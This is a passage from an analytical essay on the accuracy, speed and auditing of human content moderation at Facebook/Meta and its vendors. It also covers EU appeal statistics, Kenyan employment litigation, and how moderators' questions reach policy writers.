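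### Experiments on speed and error

Short decision times alone don't prove that moderators are careless. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people chose which post in each of 15 pairs moderators should review first. They averaged 31.7 seconds on the first pair, 21.1 on the second and 13.2 on the last. The study attributes the drop to growing familiarity with the task. A moderator who has seen thousands of similar posts may well recognise a violation in 15 seconds, though she may also have stopped noticing how a particular post differs from the rest.

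Separating skill from haste requires varying the time allowed and counting the errors. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) did this with photographs of dogs in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*. They trained 30 people to recognise ten breeds, then showed each person 250 photographs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds each, depending on the group. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer after the picture disappeared. The time limit affected accuracy less as it grew longer. Combining several people's answers preserved label quality and identified pictures that needed more time.

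Recognising a breed is something like recognising nudity, because the evidence is visible at once. A joke about a politician's death may require the moderator to read a thread and remember an exception, so extra seconds could keep helping for much longer. Lim and colleagues also cite a study in which students understood a text better under mild time pressure but worse under severe pressure. Reading a text is closer to a moderator's work, though the students had no rulebook to apply.

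Combining several moderators' answers might help, since three people who spend 15 seconds each cost about as much as one who spends 45. Disagreements would also show which posts needed a slower review. But if all three are too rushed to notice sarcasm, they may agree on the wrong answer. Large platforms often rely on one reviewer or on software alone, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). To estimate the cost of moderation, the study assumes three reviewers for each tweet, each working at 100 tweets an hour, or 36 seconds per tweet. It bases that speed on the 600 to 800 items a day that Barrett reported.

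*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) is relevant to the highlighted words, although its participants were not moderating posts. Some saw an AI system's suggestion immediately, and others only after giving their own answer. When a timer was running, those who saw the suggestion immediately decided faster but over-relied on it more often. This also happened without a timer, so time pressure can't be the only cause. A platform could reduce the problem by hiding the yellow highlighting until the moderator has made a first judgement, but each decision would then take longer.

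Moderators are likely to be under the most pressure during a crisis. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who check AI-written drafts, the reviewer examines a draft carefully only if its apparent risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the queue grows, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. If risky drafts also arrive at the busiest times, reviewers become most selective about checking when more drafts need it. This result is theoretical and not based on measurements of moderators, but Meta faced similar conditions during the surge of Arabic and Hebrew cases in May 2021.

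None of these studies varied the time that working moderators had to apply a platform's rules. Researchers could do so using much the same set-up as *HateBuffer* (2025), but with different time limits. *HateBuffer* asked people to moderate hate speech and recorded their accuracy and completion time. It varied the display by concealing the target of an insult or softening its wording. Average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%, with no statistically significant difference between the groups.

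A platform could run a better test by randomly assigning moderators average targets of, say, 20, 40 and 80 seconds for the same mix of posts, then having policy staff re-decide a sample without a time limit. Comparing fast and slow decisions in its existing records wouldn't be enough, because hard posts take longer and also produce more mistakes. The slow decisions might look less accurate even if extra time had improved every one.

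## Checking whether decisions match the rule

Platforms already recheck a sample of their moderators' decisions, mainly to score the accuracy of the moderators and the vendors that employ them. Facebook told its vendors, including Cognizant, to put this score above every other measure.

### The audit in Phoenix

Newton reports that each week, Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions to audit. A Cognizant auditor made a new decision on each post, and Facebook employees checked some of the auditor's decisions. Miguel's score was based on both rounds.

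Facebook's accuracy target was 95%, which Cognizant had never sustained for long. The site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and was at about 92% when Newton's article appeared in February 2019.

Miguel also lost a point when he removed a post correctly but chose the wrong reason. The post came down either way, but a wrong label could train Facebook's software incorrectly. Because the score combines both kinds of mistake, a score of 92% doesn't distinguish a moderator who deletes harmless posts from one who gives the wrong reason for correct removals.

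Moderators could ask an auditor to reverse a mark, which they called "getting the point back". Cognizant later made this harder by requiring a subject expert to approve the request first. Moderators whose scores stayed low received coaching and went into a remedial programme, which three former moderators said was often a pretext for getting rid of people. Some took their disputes to Facebook, but Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook had worked through its backlog.

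Disputes over auditors' rulings became personal because moderators' jobs were at stake. Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying auditors, but two former auditors said it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, said that five or six times in a year, moderators tried to intimidate him into changing a ruling, waiting by his car and threatening to beat him up. He started bringing a gun to work. In Dublin, the vendor CPL let go two of the moderators Barrett interviewed after about a year or less, allegedly for missing its accuracy standards.

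Appeals of this kind can make the score fairer to a moderator but less accurate. Suppose that, among a moderator's 55 cases, an auditor marks two correct decisions wrong and two wrong decisions correct. The mistakes cancel out, so the score happens to be correct. If the moderator then appeals the first two and wins, her score ends up 3.6 percentage points too high, because she has no reason to mention the other two.

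### What 55 cases can show

With 55 audited cases, a moderator can make two errors and score 96.4%. A third takes her down to 94.5%, below the target. Suppose that auditors would agree with exactly 95% of all her decisions if they checked every one. The chance that a random sample of 55 contains no more than two errors is

0.95⁵⁵ + 55 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁴ + 1,485 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵³ ≈ 0.060 + 0.172 + 0.245 = 0.477.

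The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two errors. She therefore misses the target in about 52% of weeks, although her work is exactly as good as Facebook asked for.

| Auditors' agreement if they checked everything | Weeks below 95% with 55 audited cases |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 92% |
| 92% | 83% |
| 95% | 52% |
| 97% | 23% |
| 98% | 10% |

Small changes in sample size matter too. With five more cases, for a total of 60, three errors give exactly 95%, so the 95% moderator falls short in only 35% of weeks, even though she works no differently.

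Combining several weeks of cases makes the score more reliable. Over four weeks, or 220 cases, a moderator whose true rate is 97% misses the target about 3.5% of the time, compared with 23% in a single week. A moderator whose true rate is 90% has less than a 1% chance of meeting it. But a month passes before anyone acts on a bad score.

The site's score is far more precise. Newton puts the Phoenix workforce at about 1,000 moderators, so auditors would check about 55,000 cases a week. A score based on that many cases will usually be within a quarter of a percentage point of the score auditors would get by checking every case. Phoenix's three-point shortfall was therefore too large to be sampling error, and Facebook could reasonably raise it with Cognizant.

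But if every moderator in Phoenix had worked at the site's average of 92%, five out of six would have missed the target in any given week. Cognizant could hardly have dismissed them all, so managers would have had to choose whom to pursue. That fits the former moderators' suspicion about the remedial programme.

### Scoring 90% by doing nothing

A moderator who leaves up every post, including those she can't read, will still score 90% if only 10 in every 100 break the rules. If only four do, she will score 96% and exceed Facebook's target. Some queues may have this few violations. A policy manager at the Phoenix site told Newton that most of what moderators saw was very mild, and that people often reported posts simply because they didn't want to see them.

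Kappa guards against this by allowing for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The moderator who leaves everything up agrees with the auditor on 90% of posts. Chance would also produce 90% agreement, since she always answers "leave up" and the auditor gives that answer on 90% of posts. Her kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), which is zero.

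A second moderator reads the posts. She removes eight of the ten violations and eight harmless posts. That makes ten errors, so she also scores 90%. But she removes 16 posts and leaves 84, so chance agreement is 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90, or 0.772, and her kappa is about 0.56.

| 100 posts, 10 of which break the rules | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Accuracy score | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
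| Leaves everything up | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Reads the posts | 8 | 8 | 90% | 0.56 |

A platform could use kappa to detect an office that approved every post it couldn't read, but kappa combines missed violations and wrongful removals in one number. Half of the second moderator's removals are wrong, which matters a great deal to the people whose posts she deleted, but the platform couldn't tell this from her kappa of 0.56. It would learn more by counting the two kinds of error separately.

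### When the moderator and the auditor are both wrong

Miguel's more basic complaint, he told Newton, was that the accuracy score was "fake" because "accuracy is only judged by agreement." If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant would count the decision as correct.

Facebook's own check of the auditors offers some protection, because an employee at headquarters would probably recognise a heroin sale. But it covers only some of the audited cases and works only if that employee knows the right answer. The two moderators who reviewed the post about Abdullah Öcalan's imprisonment agreed, and a Facebook employee working from the same incomplete guidelines would probably have agreed with them.

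Phoenix's 92% could therefore have come from moderators who were right 92% of the time and auditors who made no mistakes. It could also have come from moderators and auditors who were each right 96% of the time and made their mistakes independently. If the only choice was to remove a post or leave it up, they would have agreed when both were right (0.96 × 0.96) or both were wrong (0.04 × 0.04), which adds up to about 92% of the time. In that case, the score would understate the moderators' accuracy by about four percentage points.

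Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If a team leader has taught the whole office to misread a rule that decides 5% of posts, moderators and auditors will agree on all of those posts and get them wrong. An office with a score of 92% would then be right only 87% of the time. Kappa can't detect this either, since two people who apply the same wrong rule perfectly have a kappa of 1.

Auditors sometimes have no right answer to check a decision against. When Facebook had not yet defined a "premature" death, an auditor in Phoenix could only compare a moderator's guess about John McCain's death with her own. Moderators could still lose points over such posts.

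### Better ways to check

The most direct remedy is for the policy writers to pick, say, 200 real posts at random, decide each one and write down the reason before anyone at a vendor sees them. Software would then add the posts to the queues of moderators and auditors without marking them as tests. If everyone in an office gives the same wrong answer, the office has probably invented its own rule or missed an update. If its moderators disagree with each other, the rule's wording may be unclear.

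Three writers spending five minutes on each of 200 posts would need 50 hours in total. Their disagreements would also be useful, because a vendor shouldn't penalise moderators over a post that the rule's writers can't agree on. The answers would need regular review, since an outdated test would spread mistakes much as CPL's old toddler video did.

In a blind double review, two people judge the same post without seeing each other's decision, and a policy specialist settles their disagreements. An auditor who can see the first decision may be more inclined to accept it, much as people in the timed experiments relied too heavily on an AI system's suggestion. Hiding auditors' names would also help, since Phoenix's moderators evidently knew which auditor to wait for in the car park. The specialist should also review some of the cases where the two reviewers agreed, to find mistakes they both made.

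Platforms also need to break the results down by language and by rule. A site might audit 9,500 English posts and 500 Amharic ones. If its moderators get 97% of the English posts right and 70% of the Amharic ones, the site scores 95.7% overall and meets its target, even though almost a third of the Amharic decisions are wrong.

A random sample of the whole site's work won't give reliable error rates for small groups of posts. It takes about 400 cases to estimate an error rate of around 10% to within three percentage points, but if 5% of the posts are in Amharic, a sample of 400 will contain only about 20 of them. The platform has to draw a separate sample for each language, and for rarely used rules and exceptions. Facebook didn't have figures that detailed, so it had no error rate that could have led it to the missing Öcalan guidance.

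### What Facebook has admitted

The best-known error rate for human moderators comes from Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in a note posted in November 2018 that Facebook's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. The note is reproduced in an email released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020).

Barrett applied that 10% rate to three million posts a day and arrived at 300,000 mistakes a day. When he asked Monika Bickert about the rate, she didn't dispute it, and said that Facebook, like the rest of the industry, still had enforcement problems.

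The estimate of 300,000 mistakes a day is less certain than the error rate. It uses Barrett's figure of three million items that users or software had flagged. Zuckerberg wrote in his note that staff reviewed more than two million a day, which would give about 200,000 mistakes. Vice's figure of more than 10 million posts a week would give about 140,000 a day. All three calculations apply one error rate to every kind of post, although Zuckerberg had said that the rate varied.

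He didn't explain how Facebook measured the rate. It is close to the rate implied by Phoenix's audit score a few months later, so it may have come from the same kind of audit. If so, it counts moderators' disagreements with auditors and misses any mistakes that both made.

Zuckerberg added that the vast majority of mistakes came from "errors enforcing the nuances of our policies" rather than from disagreement about what the policies should be. An audit against the written rules would tend to produce that finding even if the policies were at fault, because only departures from the rules count as errors. When a moderator leaves up "Autistic people should be sterilized", as the rule requires, auditors mark the decision as correct.

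### ProPublica's 49 posts

In 2017 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica asked readers for posts that showed how Facebook applied its hate-speech rules, and received more than 900. It asked the company about 49 of them, all sent by people who thought moderators had made a mistake, mostly by leaving hate speech up.

Facebook admitted 22 mistakes and defended 19 decisions, so by its own account it got 54% of those 41 decisions wrong. In six other cases, the post broke the rules but no moderator had ruled on it, because users had flagged it incorrectly or its author had deleted it. Facebook said it lacked the information to answer on the remaining two.

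People sent in the posts because they objected to the decisions, so the result isn't an error rate for Facebook. But ProPublica's method had one advantage over the Phoenix audit, because the company that wrote the rules had to say what they required. Its answers showed that moderators had been clearly inconsistent. They had removed the comment "Death to the Muslims" but left up an image with a caption saying that the only good Muslim was a dead one, although both broke the rules.

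They had also removed a post in which Annie Ramsey, a feminist activist, shared a picture of a sleeping woman with other users' comments calling for rape. Her caption condemned the comments. Facebook banned her from posting for 30 days, then restored the post when ProPublica asked about it, accepting that the caption made it permissible.

Facebook defended some of the decisions as correct under its rules, so more accurate moderators would have made the same ones. It stood by its removal of "Men really are trash" as an attack based on gender. It also stood by its decision to leave up a racist picture of a black man with a fried-chicken bucket on his head, because the picture contained no specific attack on a protected group. A spokesperson conceded that the guidelines were sometimes blunter than the company would like.

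Facebook's reply, *The Ongoing Battle to Fight Hate*, acknowledged that the company still got decisions wrong and promised better tools and more staff. It also said that Facebook deleted around 66,000 posts reported as hate speech each week. That figure indicates the workload but not how many of the deletions were correct.

### Complaints in the European Union

More recent figures come from reports that platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. The law lets users complain to a platform about its decisions and then take the dispute to an outside body. Platforms must disclose error rates for their automated systems, as the European Commission explains, but the law does not require the same for human moderators.

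Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says the company regularly audits random samples of decisions by both software and human reviewers, but its section on accuracy gives results only for software. In the first half of 2025, Meta later restored 4.1% of what its systems had acted on automatically across Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so Meta can evidently break such results down by language.

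The complaint figures are a little more informative about people's decisions, because some rules depend on software much less than others. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's totals.

| Facebook in the EU, January to June 2025 | Posts removed | Removed by software | Complaints about removals | Restored, as a share of complaints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 396,344 | 55% |
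| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16% |
| All rules | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35% |

Human reviewers made most of the removals for bullying and for violence, and Meta reversed itself on about one complaint in six. The restored posts were 3.6% of everything removed under those two rules. Neither number is an error rate, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removed never complain, and the second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake. Meta cautions about its automated figures that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

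Comparing platforms is harder still. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the official reports for the second half of 2025 and found that large platforms had reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. YouTube's moderators may be better, but YouTube also suspended users 1.5 million times for making unfounded complaints, which suggests that it receives many weak ones. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a lower overall reversal rate, 30% of 165 million appealed decisions since the law took effect.

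How accurate TikTok's moderation appears depends heavily on which decisions are counted. For the same half-year, TikTok reported that later checks had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. TikTok could still reverse almost half of the decisions users complain about. If it removes 1,000 videos, 24 of them wrongly, users might complain about 50 removals, including 23 of the wrong ones, and TikTok would reverse 46% of those 50. Very little of this concerns human moderators, because software alone made 94.1% of TikTok's removals in the EU in the first half of 2026 (Social Media Today, 2026).

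Outside reviewers disagree with platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes brought by users, checks whether decisions followed the platform's own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes brought between April 2025 and March 2026. In the nearly 3,000 cases where staff could see the post, they overturned 59% of the decisions.

In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's nude picture even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules required. Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

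The reviewers disagreed most with platforms' decisions to leave posts up, overturning 63% of them, and 70% when the complaint concerned hate speech. By contrast, when people who had reported a Facebook post complained to Meta that it was still up, Meta removed it about 10% of the time. The two groups of posts are different, and people probably take their strongest cases to an outside body, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Meta's review of these complaints misses violations that an independent reader of the same rules would find.

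Some published totals make platforms look worse than this evidence warrants. In Maynard's count, platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that outside bodies decided. But Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user by default when a platform fails to hand over a post, and it did so more than 7,000 times in the year. Counting those rulings as defeats would raise the centre's own figure from 59% to 88%, even though nobody had examined the posts.

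Meta has also begun to publish a worldwide figure. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the share of correct removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, or about one mistake in every ten. This can't be compared directly with Zuckerberg's similar rate from 2018, because the new figure includes removals by software and leaves out violations that Meta failed to remove, while the old one covered review teams' decisions both to remove content and to leave it up.

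The standard of comparison can also change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a steady rate of mistakes for late 2025, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Over the same months, the estimated share of Instagram views that included nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training, which had changed how reviewers labelled the sample. The rise may therefore reflect a change in what reviewers counted as nudity rather than in what users posted.

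## Getting questions and local knowledge back to the writers

An audit can show a platform that moderators departed from a rule, but rarely why. The moderators often know the reason, and they notice when a rule misses an insult or gives an absurd result. But anything they want to tell the policy team has to go through the vendor first.

### The path of a question

In 2019, BuzzFeed News described how questions reached Facebook from Cognizant, where moderators rarely dealt with Facebook employees directly. When a moderator found a rule unclear, a team leader logged the question in a spreadsheet, and Cognizant's senior staff put the logged questions to Facebook. The Facebook employees who explained policy to vendors did not write it, so they might have to pass a question on to those who did. Any answer came back through the same chain of people.

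Moderators said that questions on the spreadsheet often went unanswered. Sometimes one moderator got an answer that nobody passed on, so others asked the same question again. Over Christmas 2018 the vendors' offices stayed open, but Facebook's replies slowed so much that many moderators believed its staff had taken the holidays off.

Small losses at each step add up. If a question passes through four people and each passes on 80% of what they receive, only about 41% of questions reach the policy writers. If answers get lost at the same rate on the way back, moderators receive a reply to about 17% of their questions. Some filtering is useful, because the guidelines already answer many questions and a team leader can point to the right page. But a team leader who wrongly believes a rule is clear will also filter out the questions the policy team most needs to hear.

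Newton's sources said Cognizant's managers were afraid of annoying the client, which gave them another reason to hold questions back. While a question went unanswered, someone at the vendor had to guess.

Cognizant guessed wrong after the rapper XXXTentacion was murdered, when its team leaders told moderators to mark posts mocking his death as cruel. That label blurred the post and sent its author a warning, even if the post called XXXTentacion an abuser. A former moderator said some users lost "completely valid posts" condemning domestic abuse.

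The team leaders eventually reported these posts to Facebook as a trend, and Facebook told them to allow the mockery instead. Moderators then overcorrected. One recalled that users could make cruel jokes about murder in general, as long as the punchline was XXXTentacion.

Facebook told moderators that this man was exempt, but gave no reason that fitted the written rule, since no court had convicted him. They could only memorise his name as an exception. If Facebook wanted to let people condemn his violence, a sentence saying so would have helped moderators separate those posts from jokes about murder.

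An Accenture team in Facebook's Austin offices reviewed decisions by moderators and software, looking for inconsistencies that might mean a policy needed changing. Even with the team in Facebook's own building, one worker described "a communication bottleneck going both directions".

### The view from the platforms

Platform employees describe much the same gap. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) reports on six online workshops she ran in June and July 2022 with 33 people from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations, who had a combined 230 years of experience in content moderation. In each workshop, participants listed the obstacles to moderating well, mapped the current process, and then redrew the maps as if they had no practical constraints.

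Industry participants said other employees had little access to moderators' daily experience, so the company largely left it out when developing policies, procedures and products. A data scientist who had worked at Facebook said contractors were "partitioned off somewhere else", where the rest of the company couldn't see what they were doing. Another participant described a "gap between policy and protocol", meaning that the steps written for reviewers may differ from what the platform wants.

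The study is seriously limited here because, as Blackwell acknowledges, it doesn't include workers in the most precarious jobs. Nine participants had been moderators, but some of them were volunteers. Most participants were Western, and some were people Blackwell knew through her own career, which included jobs at Facebook and Twitter. The study is therefore better evidence of what headquarters didn't know than of what vendors' moderators would have said. It is fairly convincing about headquarters because many participants were describing what their own employers didn't know.

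Visiting a vendor and asking questions may not be enough. Sarah Roberts, a workshop participant and former Twitter researcher, said vendors' employees did not seem free to speak during site visits, perhaps because of pressure from management. She added that moderators who saw only a small piece of the work might not understand what the people building their tools were asking.

Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice-president in charge of outsourced moderation, had a better impression. He told Barrett that he spoke with moderators out of their bosses' hearing and that they expressed pride in protecting people. Both accounts may be accurate, because a moderator can be proud of her work and still hesitate to tell a vice-president of her employer's biggest client that one of the client's rules makes no sense.

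### Why so little gets through

Asking a question burdens the moderator and the vendor, while most of the benefit goes to others. A moderator with a target of 50 seconds per post who spends five minutes raising a problem must save ten seconds on each of 30 other posts to make up the time. The vendor pays for those minutes and may look incompetent to Facebook. If Facebook then improves the rule, every vendor benefits, including competitors that never asked.

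A vendor that depends on one large client will also be careful about criticising that client's rules, because it has a lot to lose from a strained relationship. Capital FM reported in April 2026 that Sama had issued redundancy notices in Nairobi after failing to persuade its client to keep a contract. Nothing suggests that Sama lost the work by asking too many questions.

The platform's own employees may have little reason to seek out criticism. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook and Twitter, told Blackwell that working with outsourcing sites was gruelling and time-consuming. Facebook's performance reviews rewarded new features instead, so people dropped the work.

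Non-disclosure agreements stop moderators from discussing a confusing rule with their counterparts at another vendor, which makes it harder to discover that others share the problem. In Nairobi, a moderator of Amharic posts said in a court affidavit that colleagues mistrusted one another because everyone feared being reported to management. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that, in a later lawsuit, 30 former moderators accused Meta and Sama of dismissing people who did not conform. These are claims by people suing the companies, but moderators who believe them will keep their objections to themselves.

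Turnover affects both the moderators and Facebook's own employees. Chandra said that few moderators left, but Facebook would not give Barrett a figure, and Barrett's other evidence suggested that they rarely stayed more than a year or two. One of Blackwell's participants said that many people on some of Facebook's own safety teams also left within a year. When a question takes months to answer, both the moderator who asked it and the employee who understood it may have left.

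### Would direct contact make Meta an employer?

Employment law gives a platform another reason to avoid direct contact with contract moderators. Chandra told Barrett that Facebook did not "drive the day-to-day activities" of reviewers because its vendors managed them. In court, this arrangement helps the company argue that it doesn't employ the reviewers. Kenya's Court of Appeal, in *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), recorded Meta's argument that Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, worked for Sama, which accepted full responsibility as his employer. A lawyer might reasonably worry that Meta would weaken this argument if its staff answered moderators' questions and told them how to decide particular posts.

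Sama's moderators sued over losing their jobs. On 2 June 2023, Justice Byram Ongaya of Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court found that Meta was their "primary or principal" employer and that Sama was merely its agent (*Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, 2023).

The judge relied mostly on how Meta's review software managed the moderators, and little on conversations between them and Meta's staff. The software assigned them each post, gave them the rules to apply, measured their speed and accuracy, and tracked their time, including bathroom breaks. Sama's managers reflected its performance figures in moderators' payslips. The judge concluded that Meta provided the work, controlled how moderators did it and paid for it through Sama.

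By this reasoning, Meta would still have been the employer if it had ignored every question from Nairobi. Answering them would have added some evidence of Meta's control, but the software already provided plenty.

The judge also relied on the fact that nobody had shown the court a contract dividing an employer's duties among the companies. Sama said it provided its service to another Meta contractor, which the companies did not identify. The judge accepted that Meta could outsource the work, but said it had to show which company had which duties to the moderators. He contrasted the case with a 2022 decision about a logistics company, where the court saw the outsourcing agreement and found that the contractor was the workers' only employer. A platform worried about liability might therefore gain more from a clear contract than from avoiding contact with its moderators.

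In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British group supporting the moderators, welcomed the decision. But the ruling was interim, and the Court of Appeal set aside its orders on 20 September 2024. According to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the appeal judges said that Ongaya had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into disputed facts and law before a trial. In a separate decision the same day, they allowed the moderators' case against Meta to proceed in Kenya.

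The appeal therefore removed the 2023 finding but did not establish that Meta wasn't the employer, and that question still appeared to be open in late 2026. In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described the litigation as a test of whether Meta could step back because it had never formally employed the moderators. The Kenyan government may not be eager for Meta to lose. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), which covers a different case, argues that Kenya wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken the company's side.

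The legal risk is real, but it doesn't explain the weak channel very well. Facebook already sent vendors detailed instructions, and after the undercover film in Dublin it put its own policy staff in CPL's office twice a week. Receiving a question also gives a platform no extra control over anyone. It could send a written answer to all its vendors at once, as it does when it updates the guidelines, without supervising the moderator who asked.

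### Frontline knowledge and central control

The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied a similar problem in public services. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that teachers, police officers, welfare officials and other frontline workers make policy by using discretion. They have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines, and for the public those routines are the policy. Adding rules doesn't necessarily restore control, because workers with a long and contradictory rulebook have to choose which parts to enforce.

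Evidence from moderation supports much of this. The Indian moderator who skipped every post that needed de-ranking in effect ended de-ranking for her part of the queue, though no policy writer had decided to do so.

But moderators have less discretion than most of the workers Lipsky described. A police officer on patrol is hard to supervise, while software times a moderator's decisions and an auditor decides some of the same cases again. Much of the discretion has moved up to the vendor's team leaders and interpreters. The team leader in Phoenix who invented a test for images of erotic choking, for example, made policy for other people to apply. A platform that wants to know how its rules work in practice should therefore question team leaders and interpreters as well as moderators.

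The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people know most of the world only through simplified pictures of it, and that decision-makers need trained experts to gather and organise the facts. The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who are cut off from the people a policy affects lose knowledge they need. He wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it.

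Dewey's argument fits the translated Quechua policy, whose faults were obvious to the moderators. The writers could not have found them by studying the English text more carefully.

Dewey's point that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches only partly applies to moderators. A Kenyan who reviews posts from Tanzania may know the language well, but it is Tanzanian users who lose their posts or receive the threats. So Dewey's argument also supports listening to users and local organisations, who may disagree with the moderators.

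Lippmann's argument is stronger when a problem is visible only in the total. If 2,000 posts of a new kind arrive in a month and 1,000 moderators share them evenly, each moderator will see two and may think nothing of them, while a central team can see all 2,000. BSR likewise needed Meta's data to find that the company wrongly removed more Arabic posts than Hebrew ones relative to the number of users, which no individual moderator could have found.

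Central control also has advantages where local people have a stake in the decision. During a conflict, moderators may sympathise with one side or fear it. The Ethiopian moderators threatened by rebels, for example, had reason to fear them. A rule from headquarters limits how far moderators can favour a side, and it lets them tell angry neighbours that the decision was not theirs.

Consistency is another argument for deciding centrally. When Facebook tested the instruction "use your judgment", its moderators often disagreed. One of Blackwell's participants warned that slow, inconsistent enforcement encourages determined rule-breakers, because a scammer who expects three days before removal may decide the scam is worth the effort. Another said that telling reviewers to follow their intuition would leave "no consistency whatsoever".

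Moderation seems to need a division of labour like the one in Dewey's example. Moderators and users are well placed to report where a rule goes wrong, while a central team is usually better placed to change it for everyone. This fails if the reports never reach the central team, or if the team answers them without giving a reason.

### Ways to improve the channel

In 2020 Barrett proposed ending outsourcing. Platforms would gradually hire moderators as employees, many from the vendors' workforce, and double their total number. One senior official would oversee both the policies and their enforcement. Barrett thought it often made more sense for moderators to work in or near the countries whose posts they reviewed, so they wouldn't have to move to California.

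Valera Zaicev, one of his interviewees, had experienced something close to this while working for CPL in Dublin. He spent his first year in Facebook's own building, reviewing posts from the former Soviet republics in Russian and other languages. He spoke every day with Facebook employees who knew the region, and said they could "guide us and teach us". CPL then moved him to its own building about two miles away, where his team leaders did not know the region's slurs, political tensions or dangerous groups. He said the quality of the work declined.

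Lost contact may not have been the main cause. Zaicev's target also rose from 60–80 posts a day to 350, which cut the average time per post in an eight-hour shift from at least six minutes to about 82 seconds. He blamed both the higher target and the lack of expert help. His account suggests that contact with specialists is valuable, but it can't show how much it would help at the faster pace.

Chandra defended outsourcing on much the same grounds as Osofsky and Silver, and gave the example of vendors moving people quickly during political unrest in Hong Kong and Iran. Facebook could have hired its own staff to cover the same languages around the clock. If employing each of its 15,000 reviewers directly had cost an extra $50,000 a year, the total would have been $750 million, or about 4% of its $18.5 billion profit in 2019. Doubling the workforce would have cost far more, and Facebook would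 still have found it harder to reassign people quickly.

If platforms hired moderators directly, vendors would no longer filter what moderators report, but the platform's own hierarchy would remain and their questions could still go unanswered. Jan Smole, who had worked at Facebook and TikTok, told Blackwell that communication was top-down and that even engineering and policy teams struggled to convince chief executives of a problem they had found.

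Another option is to give local teams more discretion, as Brian Fishman, who formerly led Facebook's policy on terrorism and dangerous organisations, has suggested. This would be quicker than waiting for headquarters during breaking news, and it could draw on knowledge that the policy writers lack. But vendors already use discretion unofficially, as Cognizant did in its first answer about XXXTentacion. Official discretion would improve on this only if local teams had to record their decisions and reasons where the policy writers could see them.

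A platform could make such decisions expire after, say, three days unless the policy team confirmed them. That would limit the damage from a bad guess and force headquarters to respond. This arrangement would be riskier in a civil war, where biased or frightened staff in one office could do a lot of harm in three days.

Direct suggestion channels let moderators propose policy changes while leaving the decision with the writers. By September 2019 Facebook had introduced a new way for vendors' moderators to make such suggestions, according to BuzzFeed News. A channel alone won't overcome moderators' reasons for staying silent. The platform would also have to exclude the time spent on a question from handling-time targets and suspend audit penalties on affected posts until it replied. Sending each answer to every vendor would stop moderators from repeatedly asking the same question.

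The questions would be useful even before anyone answered them. If one rule produces 300 questions a month and a similar rule produces ten, the wording of the first probably needs revising. Vendors might send fewer trivial questions, and more important ones, if the platform paid them for each question that led to a change.

Unions could raise problems without identifying the moderator who noticed them. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports that a Kenyan court has granted outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements. But unions usually bargain over pay and conditions, so for this to work they would also have to take an interest in how content rules are worded.

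Some local knowledge reaches platforms from outside the vendors. Meta has a network of more than 400 organisations and researchers in 113 countries, called Trusted Partners, who report dangerous posts and advise on local problems. One of Blackwell's participants, from the Middle East, had worked with groups in several countries to compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook. They did this unpaid and never saw the company apply the lists. Facebook had said it would include the material in its language models, so it may have used some of it without telling them. But people who never hear what became of their work are less likely to help again.

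The Oversight Board can demand an explanation from Meta, which these groups can't, and its Öcalan case uncovered an exception that the company had lost for three years. But the Board takes its cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals, and decides only a few of them. A moderator in Nairobi who suspected that an exception was missing would still have had to start by asking her team leader.

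## The same chain in AI training

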